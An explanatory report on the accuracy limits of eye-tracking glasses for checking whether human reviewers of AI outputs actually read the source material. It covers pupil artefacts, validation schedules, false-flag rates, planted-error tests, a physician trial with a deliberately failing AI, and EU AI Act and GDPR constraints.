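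The safest targets are therefore unrelated to the behaviour under review. Validation dots meet this condition. So would a short code in small print that appears at a random place on the screen about every 20 minutes and that the reviewer has to type before continuing. A reviewer who types the code correctly must have looked at it, or very close to it, at some point while it was visible. The software could compare the code's position with the recorded gaze without assuming anything about whether the reviewer had read the document.

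## Tests of how pupil size and gaze direction distort each other

Eye-tracking glasses can report a gaze movement that never happened, even if they have not slipped. Most trackers use the centre of the pupil to work out where the eye points, but the iris does not open evenly, so the centre moves slightly as the pupil widens or narrows. The software then calculates a turn of the eye from this shift, an error called the pupil-size artefact. The opposite problem, foreshortening error, occurs when the eye turns and the tracker reports a change in pupil size that did not happen.

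The centre of the pupil shifts slightly as the pupil widens, typically by 0.05 mm sideways per millimetre of widening, though this varies between people. A pupil that widens by 2 mm would therefore shift by 0.1 mm. The corneal reflection stays where it is, so the line between it and the pupil centre changes just as it would if the eye had turned. One degree of real rotation changes that line by about 0.09 mm, so the gaze error is a little over 1 degree, or more than two lines of text on a monitor.

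*The pupil-size artefact (PSA) across time, viewing direction, and different eye trackers* compared two desk-mounted trackers. The size of the artefact depended on the angle between the person's line of sight and the camera, and it differed from person to person. It stayed stable over time for each person, which makes correction possible.

### Comparing cameras with search coils

People's eyes may really turn a little when the light changes. A search coil can show whether they do, because its signal depends on where the eye points, not on the size of the pupil. The coil is a small loop of wire placed on the eye, inside a magnetic field. People wear it in a contact lens, while surgeons can implant one in a monkey's eye.

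Kimmel, Mammo and Newsome (2012), in *Tracking the eye non-invasively*, recorded a monkey's eye with a coil and a camera at the same time. The monkey looked at a dot while the screen abruptly became brighter or darker, and the researchers used the coil to check that the monkey's gaze stayed on the dot. The camera's gaze data drifted slowly as the pupil changed size.

Drewes and colleagues did a similar test on people. The camera-based tracker reported gaze shifts between narrow and wide pupils, the largest over 2 degrees, while the coil recorded steady fixation. Participants also looked at a grid of 25 known points. The coil's error was almost the same with narrow pupils (0.52 degrees) as with wide ones (0.54), but the camera's rose from 0.38 to 0.98.

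*Do pupil-based binocular video eye trackers reliably measure vergence?* provides evidence without using coils. People looked at a target 77 cm away while the light changed, and the tracker's measurement of the angle between their eyes changed by up to 2 degrees. The corneal reflections stayed in place, but they would have moved if the eyes had really turned.

The artefact varies widely between people. Drewes, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Smaller Is Better*, tested 39 people with a desk-mounted tracker as the screen went from black to white. The average shift in measured gaze was 2.6 degrees, but it ranged from 0.3 to 5.2, and a person's two eyes differed by an average of 1 degree. The average error for a tracker model is therefore a poor estimate of the error for a particular reviewer.

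The false movement reached an average peak speed of about 8 degrees a second, too slow for most software to classify as a saccade. But some software, including the program in the intensive-care study, ends a fixation when gaze moves beyond a set angle. Such software could count one long look as two or more.

### Four head-worn trackers on bright and dark screens

None of the tests above used glasses. In *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers* (December 2025), Salari, Niehorster and colleagues tested four head-worn trackers and, for comparison, the desk-mounted EyeLink 1000 Plus. Twenty-four people took part, but only six wore the Tobii glasses, which arrived late in the study.

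Participants sat in a dark, black-walled room with their heads on a chin rest, 93 cm from a monitor. The screen was white for 10 seconds and then black for 10 seconds, three times for each tracker. In the second half of each period, participants looked at a small grey target in the centre. Their pupils averaged 2.88 mm on the white screen and 5.05 mm on the black screen. The researchers compared each white period with the black one that followed it, so slippage had only a few seconds to affect the result.

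| Tracker | Apparent shift | Shift at 65 cm | Error, white screen | Error, black screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil Neon | 0.94° | 1.1 cm | 1.36° | 1.41° |
| EyeLink (desk-mounted) | 0.95° | 1.1 cm | 0.30° | 0.89° |
| Tobii Pro Glasses 2 | 1.49° | 1.7 cm | 0.81° | 1.88° |
| SMI | 1.81° | 2.1 cm | 1.47° | 2.46° |
| Pupil Core | 3.46° | 3.9 cm | 1.79° | 3.02° |

The shift in recorded gaze can be much larger than the change in error. If recorded gaze moves from 1.7 degrees left of a target to 1.7 degrees right, it has shifted by 3.4 degrees, but the error is the same. An employer who compares only the accuracy of the glasses in bright and dark conditions could miss a shift large enough to move recorded gaze into another panel.

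The error increased significantly on the black screen with the EyeLink, the SMI and the Pupil Core. The Tobii's error more than doubled, but with six people the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. (The paper's abstract nevertheless counts the Tobii among the trackers with a significant change.)

The Neon's average error hardly changed, but some people's data were more accurate on the white screen and others' on the black one. The Neon estimates gaze from whole images of the eyes and, as far as Salari and colleagues know, does not locate the pupil first. They guess that its maker trained the neural network on eyes with a range of pupil sizes, which would reduce the artefact without removing it.

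The reported shifts are probably a little too high. They are average distances, which can't be negative, so small random differences between one look and the next increase them even if pupil size has no effect. The average distance between two white periods would show the size of this increase, but the researchers do not report it. Random differences are unlikely to explain the Pupil Core's 3.46 degrees, but they could account for a noticeable part of the Neon's 0.94 degrees.

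Pupil size had less consistent effects on precision and data loss. On the white screen, the EyeLink's gaze points were significantly less scattered and the SMI's varied significantly less from one sample to the next. The Pupil Core tended to be more precise on the black screen, but not significantly. Data loss differed significantly between the screens only for the SMI. The Pupil Core lost up to 20% of a person's samples on the white screen and up to 27% on the black one.

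These results do not show that dark screens are worse in themselves, because the researchers calibrated every tracker on a white screen. Earlier work with the SMI glasses suggests that trackers do best in the light used for calibration. Nobody has yet repeated the test after calibrating in the dark.

*Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* tested three virtual-reality headsets and found a similar pattern in one, the HTC Vive Pro Eye. Its gaze error rose by 0.70 degrees in a later block of trials with a darker background, as pupils widened from 3.61 to 4.71 mm. A steady loss of accuracy over the session doesn't fit these results well, because the error in the regular validations also rose on the dark background and fell again when the background returned to grey.

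### Reading at a constant brightness

Mental effort alone should cause little false movement in the recorded gaze. If the shift is proportional to the change in pupil size, Salari and colleagues' figures imply 0.4 degrees per millimetre for the Neon and 1.6 for the Pupil Core. If hard thinking dilates the pupil by 0.2 mm, the recorded gaze would then move by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees, less than the height of one line of text.

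But pupils change by more than that during ordinary reading. *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye-tracking data* (Culemann, Heine and Hooge, 2025) reports a study in which people read chapters of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* on bright, medium and dark screens. The researchers recorded eye movements with a desk-mounted EyeLink, analysed data from 30 of the readers, and estimated the false gaze movement from each person's own artefact.

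| Screen | Median pupil size | Typical range within a chapter | False shift, sideways | False shift, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 2.89 mm | 0.78 mm | 0.39° | 0.24° |
| Medium | 4.14 mm | 1.38 mm | 0.58° | 0.69° |
| Dark | 5.32 mm | 1.38 mm | 0.64° | 1.03° |

The false shifts are the differences in measured gaze position between a reader's narrowest and widest pupils, leaving out the most extreme 5% of measurements, so the error at most moments would be smaller. A shift of 1.03 degrees is still more than two lines of ordinary text on a monitor, and it occurred without any change in the screen's brightness.

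Pupils can also change size because a person settles down. In *Eye tracker calibration*, one experienced participant looked at the same dot 80 times over about four minutes. The participant's pupils narrowed from about 5.5 to 3.5 mm under constant light. For this person, each millimetre of change in pupil size produced an error of about 1 degree in recorded gaze, so the narrowing would have shifted recorded gaze by about 2 degrees.

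### When turning the eye changes the measured pupil

The pupil looks narrower as the eye turns away from the camera, by the same cosine that some software uses to locate the eyeball:

measured width = true width × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the direction the pupil points and the direction to the camera. If a 4 mm pupil points 10 degrees away from the camera, its measured width is 3.94 mm. At 20 degrees, it is 3.76 mm. This false change of 0.24 mm is slightly larger than the real difference that Pan and colleagues found between easy and hard sums.

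Cameras in glasses often film the eye from a steep angle, where each degree of eye rotation changes the measured pupil size more. With the camera 40 degrees to one side, the same pupil measures 3.06 mm. If the eye turns 10 degrees towards the camera, the measurement rises to 3.46 mm, and if it turns 10 degrees away, the measurement falls to 2.57 mm. Measurements from real trackers deviate from the formula because the cornea bends light. Some software corrects much of the error with a three-dimensional model of the eye.

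A shift in gaze can produce a false change in measured pupil size as large as the real changes researchers hope to measure. Mathôt and colleagues describe a set-up in which looking down raised the measured pupil size by 10%, about as much as the largest real change in Kahneman and Beatty's memory experiment.

### Removing the jump at each saccade

In *Mapping and Correcting the Influence of Gaze Position on Pupil Size Measurements*, Hayes and Petrov used artificial eyes with fixed pupils to map the error in measured pupil size at each gaze position, then corrected it with a geometric model. Their method is accurate, but the operator has to measure the distances between the eye, the camera and the screen and keep them constant.

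Stribos, Koevoet and colleagues (2026), in *Snip & Stitch*, propose a simpler correction that needs no such measurements. It relies on the difference in speed between the eye and the pupil. A saccade in their experiments typically lasted 36 to 54 milliseconds, too short a time for the pupil to change much. A sudden jump in measured pupil size from one side of a saccade to the other must therefore be mostly false. The software discards the data recorded during the saccade and removes the jump from everything after it:

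corrected size = measured size − (size just after − size just before)

If the pupil measures 4.00 mm just before a saccade and 3.90 mm just after, the software adds 0.10 mm to all later measurements. A more complex version also estimates how fast the pupil was already changing in the 100 milliseconds before the saccade, and leaves that part of the change in the data.

The researchers tested the method on five people, three of them co-authors, using two EyeLink trackers, one on the desk and one in a tower that filmed the eye through a mirror. Participants looked from a central dot to another dot 10 or 20 degrees away and then back. The simple version of the method removed 71% of the foreshortening error, and the elaborate version removed 81%.

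The researchers calculated these percentages by comparing corrected and uncorrected pupil sizes once gaze had returned to the centre, where the two should agree. They note that a method that corrected nothing would get a perfect score on this test. They therefore also checked how much pupil measurements after a saccade varied from trial to trial, and found that the correction reduced this variation.

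Each correction the method makes leaves a small error, and these errors add up. Stribos and colleagues estimate that after about ten saccades the accumulated error exceeds the error they set out to remove. A reader makes three to five saccades a second, so the method would stop helping after two or three seconds unless the reviewer kept looking back at a reference point.

Nobody has shown that removing the error at saccades works with eye-tracking glasses. This method also cannot correct errors during gradual eye movements, which are common when people can move their heads. If a reviewer turns her head while looking at one paragraph, her eyes rotate smoothly relative to the cameras in her glasses, so there is no saccade at which to make the correction.

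### Reviewing in bright and dark windows

Suppose a reviewer calibrates her glasses on a white page and then works in a dark code editor with an AI advice panel beside it. Her pupils widen by about 2 mm, and her recorded gaze moves by 1 to 4 cm, depending on the glasses. If she is reading code near the border, the dark editor could widen her pupils and shift her recorded gaze onto the panel at about the same time. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that she read the advice and thought hard about it.

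Panels that are far apart cause a different error. If the evidence is on the side where the reviewer's eyes turn towards the camera, her pupils will seem wider when she looks at it, and the evidence will seem to take more effort than the AI's answer. Swapping the panels for half the items would help cancel this error in an average, but not in the record of a single review. The size of the error also depends on how far she turns her head instead of her eyes, so two reviewers at the same desk could get different results.

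Salari and colleagues recommend calibrating in light as close as possible to the light during recording. This can remove the constant error that arises when pupils are wider or narrower during the work than during calibration. Culemann and colleagues calibrated on a medium-grey screen and needed the smallest corrections when people read on the medium screen.

The results for reading show that matched lighting cannot keep the pupils the same size for the whole session. It also can't match two windows of different brightness at once, and it doesn't reduce foreshortening error. Even a single dark window is a problem with some eye-tracking glasses, because the Tobii Pro Glasses 2 and the Pupil Core require calibration targets on a white background.

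One way to deal with two brightnesses is to calibrate twice, on a bright screen and a dark one, and combine the results according to the current pupil size:

gaze = (1 − p) × bright result + p × dark result

The number p is 0 when the pupil is as narrow as it was in the bright calibration and 1 when it is as wide as in the dark one. Drewes and colleagues found that this correction reduced the false movement to 43% of its original size. A table of each person's shift at every pupil size reduced it to 26%, but worked less well while the pupils were widening again. Culemann and colleagues' correction, which also accounts for position on the screen, reduced the typical error from 0.78 to 0.37 degrees. It required about four extra minutes of looking at targets, not counting the time spent testing the correction.

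All these corrections come from desk-mounted trackers with the person's head on a rest. If eye-tracking glasses slip, the correction could be wrong. An employer would probably do better to give every window the same background and validate the glasses on it. If reviewers must use both bright and dark windows, validating the glasses on each would at least show how much the error changes between them.

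Culemann and colleagues recommend bright screens for reading studies because they keep the pupils small and steady, which makes gaze data more accurate. But bright screens also hide the effect of effort on the pupil, which makes them a poor choice for measuring how hard a reviewer was thinking.

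## A two-hour review session worked through

Suppose a reviewer wears eye-tracking glasses for two hours while she checks 60 AI-written summaries, spending two minutes on each. The summary is in a panel on the left of her screen and the source document is in a panel on the right. Her eyes are 65 cm from the screen. The session is invented, and so is the growth of its gaze error, which rises steadily from 1 degree at the start to 3 degrees at the end. After t minutes it is

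error in degrees = 1 + t/60

Starting at 1 degree is slightly optimistic, since Alecka and colleagues measured 1.41 degrees for one pair of glasses even with people's heads on a chin rest. The steady growth is a simplification, because a frame can slip suddenly and may slip back.

### When lines, paragraphs and panels become uncertain

At 65 cm from the screen, an error of 1 degree is 1.1 cm, 2 degrees is 2.3 cm and 3 degrees is 3.4 cm. Whether that matters depends on the layout. Hooge and colleagues' rule is that the error should be less than half the distance between neighbouring objects. They give the example of a chess game. If the pieces are 4 cm apart, the error should be below 2 cm, which is about 1.4 degrees for a player whose eyes are 80 cm from the pieces.

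In this example, each panel holds six paragraphs of three lines. The lines are 0.5 cm apart, with 4 cm of blank space between paragraphs and 6 cm between the text in the two panels.

| What the employer wants to identify | Distance to the nearest neighbour | Largest acceptable error | When the error exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.5 cm | 0.25 cm (0.2°) | From the start |
| Paragraph | 4 cm | 2 cm (1.8°) | After 46 minutes, during item 23 |
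| Panel | 6 cm | 3 cm (2.6°) | After 99 minutes, during item 50 |

To tell which line a reviewer was reading, even at the start of the session, the employer would have to space lines 2.3 cm apart, so a panel 30 cm high would hold only about 13. Reading researchers sometimes space lines widely for this reason, or show one line at a time (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*), but few people would want to review documents that way.

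The gaps between paragraphs and panels are also unusually wide. With an ordinary gap of 1 cm, the largest acceptable error would be half a centimetre, and the glasses could not, at any point in the session, reliably show which of two neighbouring paragraphs the reviewer was looking at.

Panels remain more useful than they appear from the table. At the final error of 3.4 cm, recorded gaze would cross the midpoint between the panels only when the reviewer was looking within 0.4 cm of a panel's inner edge. If the gap between the panels were 1 cm, that distance would be 2.9 cm, or about an eighth of the width of a 24 cm panel.

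Glasses that slide down the nose mostly produce vertical errors, which make it hard to tell which paragraph the reviewer is looking at. It takes a sideways error to mix up the panels, so the employer might lose track of the paragraphs early in the session and still be able to tell the panels apart at the end.

The same guide to areas of interest recommends extending each area beyond its object by at least the tracker's error. In this layout, margins of 2 cm would fill the gaps between paragraphs. But wider margins also capture gaze that falls outside every object. *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest* simulated both kinds of mistake: fixations on a facial feature that the analysis assigned elsewhere, and fixations on the forehead, which had no area of its own, that the analysis assigned to a feature. In the review session, a person who stared at the blank space between two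 paragraphs while thinking about something else could be credited with reading one of them.

Small errors can change the totals as well. *Evaluation of an eye tracking setup for studying visual attention* cites research in which an error of 0.5 degrees significantly changed how long people appeared to look at different areas. An employer can check how sensitive its own results are to such errors by repeating the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas. If a reviewer passes with one set and fails with the other, the gaze data are too weak to support either verdict.

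Buyers of such a system should ask for its error under working conditions and the distances between the things it is supposed to distinguish. *Wearable Technology for “Real-World Research”* found that studies using wearable trackers hardly ever relate the error to those distances.

### Checking the glasses during the session

In a real session, the employer would not know how the error grew. It could calculate precision and data loss from the whole recording, but Niehorster and colleagues explain that measuring accuracy requires moments when the wearer is looking at a known place. The employer has to plan those moments before the session begins.

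Suppose each validation shows nine dots on the review screen and takes 30 seconds. The dots appear in random order, so the reviewer is less likely to look towards the next one early. The employer has decided in advance to accept errors up to 1.8 degrees for claims about paragraphs and 2.6 degrees for claims about panels.

| When the employer validates | Time spent | Items usable for paragraphs | Items usable for panels |
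|---|---|---|---|
| Start only | 0.5 min | Unknown | Unknown |
| Start and end | 1 min | None | None |
| Every 30 minutes | 2.5 min | 1–15 | 1–45 |
| Every 10 minutes | 6.5 min | 1–20 | 1–45 |

With a validation every 30 minutes, the glasses pass the paragraph limit at 30 minutes, with an error of 1.5 degrees, and fail it at 60 minutes, with an error of 2.0 degrees. The error crossed the limit at 46 minutes, but for all the employer knows, the frame slipped at minute 31. The employer therefore has to discard everything recorded from the last pass until the glasses pass again.

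Validating the glasses only at the start would be the most misleading choice. They would pass, and the employer might then trust paragraph-level data for all 60 items, even though the error was too large for the last 37.

Recalibrating after a failure keeps much of the session's data usable. If the employer validates every 10 minutes and each recalibration returns the error to 1 degree, the glasses fail the paragraph limit at the 50-minute and 100-minute checks. The employer loses the 10 minutes of data before each failed check and can use 50 of the 60 items, not counting recalibration time.

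Nolte, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile eye tracking in the real world*, followed a similar routine outdoors. One researcher explored a city for 130 minutes, split into 10-minute segments over three days, wearing the Neon glasses and a sun hat to shade them. The team validated the glasses before and after each segment. The median error at the start of a segment was 2.80 degrees. A reviewer who began the imaginary session with that error would fail the first validation for both panels and paragraphs.

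They validated with a handheld target 3 m away, which suited a walk through a city. An office reviewer should look at targets on her own screen, because the eye tracker's error can vary with distance. If she also consults paper documents, she needs a second set of targets where she reads them.

Software can do most of the calculation. *GlassesValidator* can handle several validations in one recording, so an analyst can see whether data quality declined and exclude recordings that are too poor. According to Niehorster and colleagues, the software finds the targets from markers on a printed poster, but someone still has to indicate by hand when each validation took place.

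Validation may also fail because of the wearer. Niehorster and colleagues say that people new to eye tracking may need several attempts because they get distracted or look away from a target too soon. The employer can allow a practice run before the session and should set the number of repeats in advance.

A temporary slip can go undetected between two good results. If the glasses fail for items 16 to 60, the employer cannot tell from gaze which paragraphs she read in those items.

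### A careful reviewer who looks careless

A constant offset does more damage than random scatter because it shifts every fixation in the same direction. Suppose the glasses have slid down the reviewer's nose, so her recorded gaze is 3.4 cm too high. The evidence that contradicts the AI's summary is in the fourth paragraph of the source. She spends 20 seconds reading all three lines of that paragraph. The software assigns each fixation to the paragraph nearest its recorded position, which is the third, so it records no time on the evidence.

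A colleague whose gaze data has the same offset skips the fourth paragraph and reads only the fifth. The software assigns those fixations to the fourth paragraph, which contains the evidence, so he appears to have studied it. An employer who compared the two reviewers would praise the wrong one.

The data would look normal, because the fixations would still form neat rows about half a centimetre apart. The employer could detect the offset only during a validation, or at some other moment when it knows where the reviewer is looking.

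If the same offset hides the reviewer's reading in 20 items, a manager may mistake one measurement error for 20 separate pieces of evidence against her.

Before acting on a verdict, the employer could shift all the gaze points up, down, left and right by the error measured at the nearest validation, and repeat the analysis after each shift. If the missing look at the fourth paragraph appears in any version, the employer should drop the accusation. The same test would remove the colleague's undeserved credit.

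### Why most flagged reviews could be sound

Now suppose the glasses work well and the employer uses a gaze test to flag inattentive reviews. The test flags 80% of inattentive reviews (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of attentive ones (its specificity). If 5% of all reviews are inattentive, 1,000 reviews would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
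| Attentive | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged reviews, or 30%, are inattentive. As with the warnings to drone monitors, most of the flags are false because attentive reviews are much more common than inattentive ones. The 60-item session would produce about eight flags, five or six of them false.

Drift makes this worse. If it raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, the test would flag 285 attentive reviews, and only 12% of all flags would be correct. Specificity would have to be about 96% for half of the flags to be correct, and about 99% for 80% of them to be.

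The assumed test is better than any shown in the experiments on AI review. Its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity imply an area under the curve of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. In the fact-checking experiment, the best model reached 0.62 when it used eye data to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Detecting inattention is a different task, but this result gives little reason to expect 0.85.

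The flags could still help the employer decide which outputs need a second review. If another person checked the 135 flagged outputs, the employer would re-examine 13.5% of the work and cover 80% of the inattentive reviews. A false flag would then take two minutes of a colleague's time.

### Planting known errors

An employer can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a post on his personal blog, Neely (2026) argues that executives who rely on human oversight should test it with known errors, track the share that reviewers find, and decide in advance when the machine has to give way to a person. This is one writer's opinion rather than a tested programme, but planting errors measures the outcome employers usually care about.

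Suppose six of the 60 summaries contain a planted error and the reviewer catches four. Her catch rate is 67%, but with so few errors her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. If she caught 40 of 60 over ten such sessions, the range would narrow to roughly 55% to 79%. Seeding errors is therefore a slow way to judge one reviewer but a much quicker way to judge a team, because ten reviewers produce 60 results in one session.

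The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones in kind and difficulty. If the AI gets 2% of its summaries wrong, the session would normally contain about one error, and planting six raises that to about seven. Reviewers may be more alert when errors are this frequent, so the measured catch rate could be higher than in ordinary work.

The employer must also count how many correct summaries each reviewer rejects. Someone has to make sure that any planted error a reviewer misses doesn't reach a customer or patient.

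Gaze data can help explain the misses. Suppose the reviewer missed the errors in items 12 and 55, and the glasses passed the validations around item 12. If her gaze never came near the relevant paragraph of the source, she may need more time or a better checking habit. If her gaze rested on it for 15 seconds, she may have misunderstood it or looked without noticing the error, and a reminder to look at the source would not help. By item 55 the gaze error is 2.8 degrees, so the glasses could show at most that she looked well inside the source panel.

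The gaze data also cover the 54 summaries without a planted error, where her decisions are weak evidence of whether she read the source. It takes both gaze data and planted-error results to identify a reviewer who catches planted errors but rarely looks at the source for other items, and who may have learned to recognise the planted ones.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

A randomised trial of an AI that classified heart sounds suggests that reviewers can engage with the evidence and still miss errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians recordings of 40 heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

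The researchers then made the AI steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw the answer, and could then change their minds. Designers call this cognitive forcing and hope it will make people think for themselves. It gives stronger evidence of engagement than a look at a panel does, because the physician has to produce a judgement.

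| Measure | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 90% | 0% |
| Physicians correct, with the AI's advice | 81% | 58% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so the physicians' 42% error rate on them is also how often they ended up agreeing with it. Those who judged the sound before seeing the AI's answer were right about 52% of these recordings, barely better than guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The published averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.09 for that gap, so it could be chance. Either way, the forced first judgement did not produce the improvement the researchers had predicted.

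The physicians who judged first did not become significantly less accurate in their judgements before seeing the AI's advice as the session went on. In the last three blocks, accuracy with the advice was lower than this unassisted accuracy. Tiredness and the mismatched pictures are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, since both would have affected the first judgements too.

Their confidence in those first judgements still fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had.

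The trial did not measure attention, so some physicians may have listened carelessly. An eye tracker could have shown whether they looked at the picture of the sound, but not whether they listened. The trial was also limited because 18 of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, the participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems fail so quickly or completely.

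The physicians also did worse with the AI than it did alone in the first ten recordings, where the AI was right 90% of the time and physicians using it were right 81% of the time. An employer who counted only the errors the physicians caught would miss the correct answers they overruled.

First judgements could still help an organisation notice a failing AI, even if they do not help the person who makes them. Suppose reviewers are right 75% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right a share a of the time, the share of items on which they disagree with it is

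0.75 × (1 − a) + 0.25 × a

This gives 30% when the AI is right 90% of the time, 45% when it is right 60% of the time, and 75% when it is always wrong. One reviewer may not notice the change, but it would be obvious to someone who tallied hundreds of first judgements. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility because they can monitor patterns across many patients.

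### Working while someone measures your gaze

Reviewers who know that their glasses record them may check the source more often, which is presumably what the employer wants, or they may just look at it more often without checking it. A reviewer can meet a minimum looking time by staring at the source panel, much as Tesla drivers learned to fit other activities between the car's attention reminders. Detecting a planted error is harder to fake, unless she can recognise which errors are planted.

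Monitoring could also make reviewers too cautious. A reviewer who fears being accused of inattention may spend so long on easy items that she has little time for hard ones, or reject sound outputs to be safe.

There seems to be little direct evidence on which of these effects is largest when people review AI outputs. Participants in experiments know that researchers are studying them, so their results may already include some of the effect of being watched. Neely says he does not expect a claims assessor or a junior lawyer who approves 50 outputs a day to do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

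An employer could test the effect by choosing at random which sessions to record with the glasses, planting similar errors in all sessions, and comparing the catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the employer would need about 290 planted errors with glasses and 290 without. At six errors per session, that is about 49 sessions of each kind, and more if reviewers differ widely. The employer should also compare how many outputs were wrongly rejected.

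### What European law asks for and forbids

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

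Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch because only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not decide whether a reviewer has two minutes or ten seconds for each output. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

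They also point out that automation bias is hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. Planted errors avoid this problem, since the employer knows the right answer in advance. Article 14 does not require employers to use eye tracking.

The Act also restricts what an employer may do with eye data, because it bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that uses a reviewer's pupils to label her stressed, bored or anxious probably infers emotion, while software that only works out which panel she looked at does not. A score for "attention" or "engagement" might count as inferring emotion, depending on how the software produces it, so an employer would need legal advice before using one.

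The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. An AI gaze test for reviewers could therefore need human oversight itself, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies. An employer needs a legal basis for recording gaze and may collect only the data that its purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Systematic monitoring will usually require a formal risk assessment first, and national employment law may add conditions. Planted errors also create personal data, but far less than a continuous recording of someone's eyes.

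Glasses with a scene camera also film colleagues, visitors and confidential papers. For recordings in public places, Nolte and colleagues suggest pausing the video at sensitive moments and blurring faces afterwards. An office could do the same, or use a desk-mounted tracker that does not film the room.

The GDPR also gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer should not let software discipline a reviewer automatically, especially when only 30% of flags are correct. A manager who approves every flag without examining it would repeat the problem the gaze test was meant to solve, because the manager would also be accepting a machine's output without checking it.

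The Act's rules start at different times. The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. Most high-risk duties, including Article 14, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and worker monitoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An employer therefore has to check the current start date for each system it uses, including the gaze test.
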